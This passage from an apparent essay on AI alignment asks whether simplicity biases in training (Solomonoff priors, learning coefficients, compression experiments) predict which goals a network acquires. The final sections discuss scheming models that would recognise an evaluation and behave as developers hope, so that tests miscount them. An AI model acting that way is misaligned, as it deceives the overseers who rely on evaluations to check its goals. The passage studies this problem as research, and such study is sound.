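Li and Teng also consider a network that was trained under one reference machine and faces data drawn from the prior of another. If the two machines' code lengths differ by at most c bits, the average excess error is of the order of

c + 4^c · η.

They note that the constants may be large, which matters because the penalty grows exponentially with c. For c = 25, the factor 4^c is about 10^15, so η would have to be around 10^−15 bits to keep the second term near 1. If c were hundreds of bits, as Kolmogorov expected, no realistic training run would bring η close to the required value.

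Changing the data is far more effective. If developers devote 1% of training to a family of rare situations, the bound for that family depends on log 100 + 100η, however rare the family was before. With η = 0.01, the second term falls from 10,000 to 1 for a family that previously made up one millionth of training. All these theorems are about forecasts, though, and a network that forecasts well could be part of a system with any of several goals.

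### The geometry of a network's parameters

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies to neural networks, suggests a measure of simplicity that doesn't start from a programming language. Its main quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the standard of accuracy rises. In a regular model, where the data determine every parameter, λ is half the number of parameters. If a network has 100 continuous parameters but only 20 affect its output, λ is 10 instead of 50.

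Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, relate this quantity to code length. They construct a program that chooses a network's parameters at random, first picking a rough region and then smaller and smaller ones, while it prints simulated data. The probability that it prints a given dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability that a Bayesian using that network would assign. Solomonoff's prior already contains this program among all the others. For n independent observations, it follows that the code length of the data, apart from a smaller term, is at most

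the loss of the best parameters + λ log n + a constant.

The reference machine affects only the constant, which includes the length of the program describing the network. With a million observations, the middle term is about 200 bits for λ = 10 and 1,000 bits for λ = 50.

The same formula implies that a Bayesian learner can come to prefer one of two solutions that fit equally well. If their learning coefficients differ by 2, the odds between them change by a factor of about n² after n observations, or a million after 1,000, because more data rule out a larger share of the slightly worse parameter settings around the less simple solution. Under a prior based on code length alone, the odds between two hypotheses with the same predictions would stay fixed.

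This is a promising way to define simplicity for a real network. But the result is only an upper bound, and a much shorter program for the same data might be unrelated to the network. If the description of the network takes 10,000 bits, the constant is also larger than the 800-bit difference in the example. And the theorem applies to Bayesian averaging over all parameters, whereas gradient descent follows one path through them.

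### Measured biases

In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues directly measured the bias of random networks. They used small networks that compute Boolean functions, which map a string of zeros and ones to a yes or no. The probability that a random network computed a given function closely followed 2^−K̃. Here K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens text by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies. The pattern barely changed when they drew the parameters in other ways.

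Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers the finding interesting but objects to treating K̃ as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and the networks as rough versions of Solomonoff's predictor. K̃ and Kolmogorov complexity can differ greatly. The digits of pi, for example, have a short program, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten them. As for the networks, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and time limit, so the resemblance doesn't explain anything. The important result is the particular bias that the experiment found.

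*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the overall magnitude of a network's parameters, which developers commonly encourage with a penalty, acts as a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. This supports the view that trained networks favour short programs, as long as training gets reasonably close to the minimum.

The most useful experiment for predicting what a network will learn is in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026). Networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. Each image contained three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small watermark from a set of random patterns. The experimenters could vary how reliable each clue was and how many watermarks a network would have to memorise.

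They assumed that a network uses the clue with the lowest total cost,

L + N × D,

where L is the cost in bits of describing the clue's rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the number of bits lost per example by using that rule. If the shape rule costs 1,000 bits more than the colour rule but saves 0.1 bits per example, the network should switch from colour to shape at about 10,000 examples. To measure L, they trained networks on data in which only one clue was informative and added up the excess loss before the networks had learned it. A rule is simple in this sense if the network learns it quickly.

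Across their setups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. More data didn't always help, because with enough examples the networks went from using the shape to using the more predictive watermarks, which might fail in a new setting. Marty and colleagues say that L depends on the learner, and that pretraining can lower it for complex rules.

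Here the network is the reference machine, and the code lengths have some predictive value. But the clues were image features that differed in how well they predicted the labels. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, D is the same for both, so more data of the same kind will never cause a switch.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites, bears more directly on goals. They trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this, so the agent evidently had a bias towards going right, but not a large one. The agent didn't understand that it was in training, so it couldn't have schemed.

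### The best case for simplicity arguments

Someone who finds these arguments informative can accept that nobody knows the exact code lengths. Simplicity explains why networks generalise, whereas counting all functions equally does not, and the different measures researchers have tried on small networks give similar results. The argument doesn't depend on whether hydrogen or something else is the simplest goal. If a thousand goals would all lead to good performance, training will produce the intended one only if it happens to favour it, and most measures of simplicity weren't designed around human intentions. Anyone who wants to rely on training to produce the intended goal should have to explain why it would.

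This is a good reason to take unintended goals seriously, but it doesn't establish their probability, because training doesn't favour the thousand goals equally. Developers choose the data to illustrate the intended goal, and pretraining supplies many of the concepts that goal requires. A bias towards simple functions also doesn't imply a bias towards simple goals. Networks may do well by favouring simple functions because the patterns in the world are often simple. But as Carlsmith points out, unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no true goal for a network to get right. If there isn't one, a bias towards simple goals would have to be a side effect of favouring simple functions.

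### Measuring the bias of actual training

To predict goals, researchers would have to measure the bias of the training process they use. They could train many networks on data in which two goals agree, changing only the random starting point, and then test them where the goals conflict. If 90 out of 100 followed the first goal, the bias would be log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, for that architecture, optimiser and data. They could then add cases of conflict to the training data to see how many it takes to reverse the preference, as in the game with the coin. They could also check whether a measure such as L or λ predicts the results of new setups.

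Even a well-measured bias might not carry over to larger models or different data. Schemers are the hardest case to measure, because a schemer that recognised the test would behave as its developers hoped, and they would wrongly count it as having the intended goal. Researchers would have to look inside the networks for evidence of their goals, or measure the bias in systems too weak to recognise a test and extrapolate to more capable ones.
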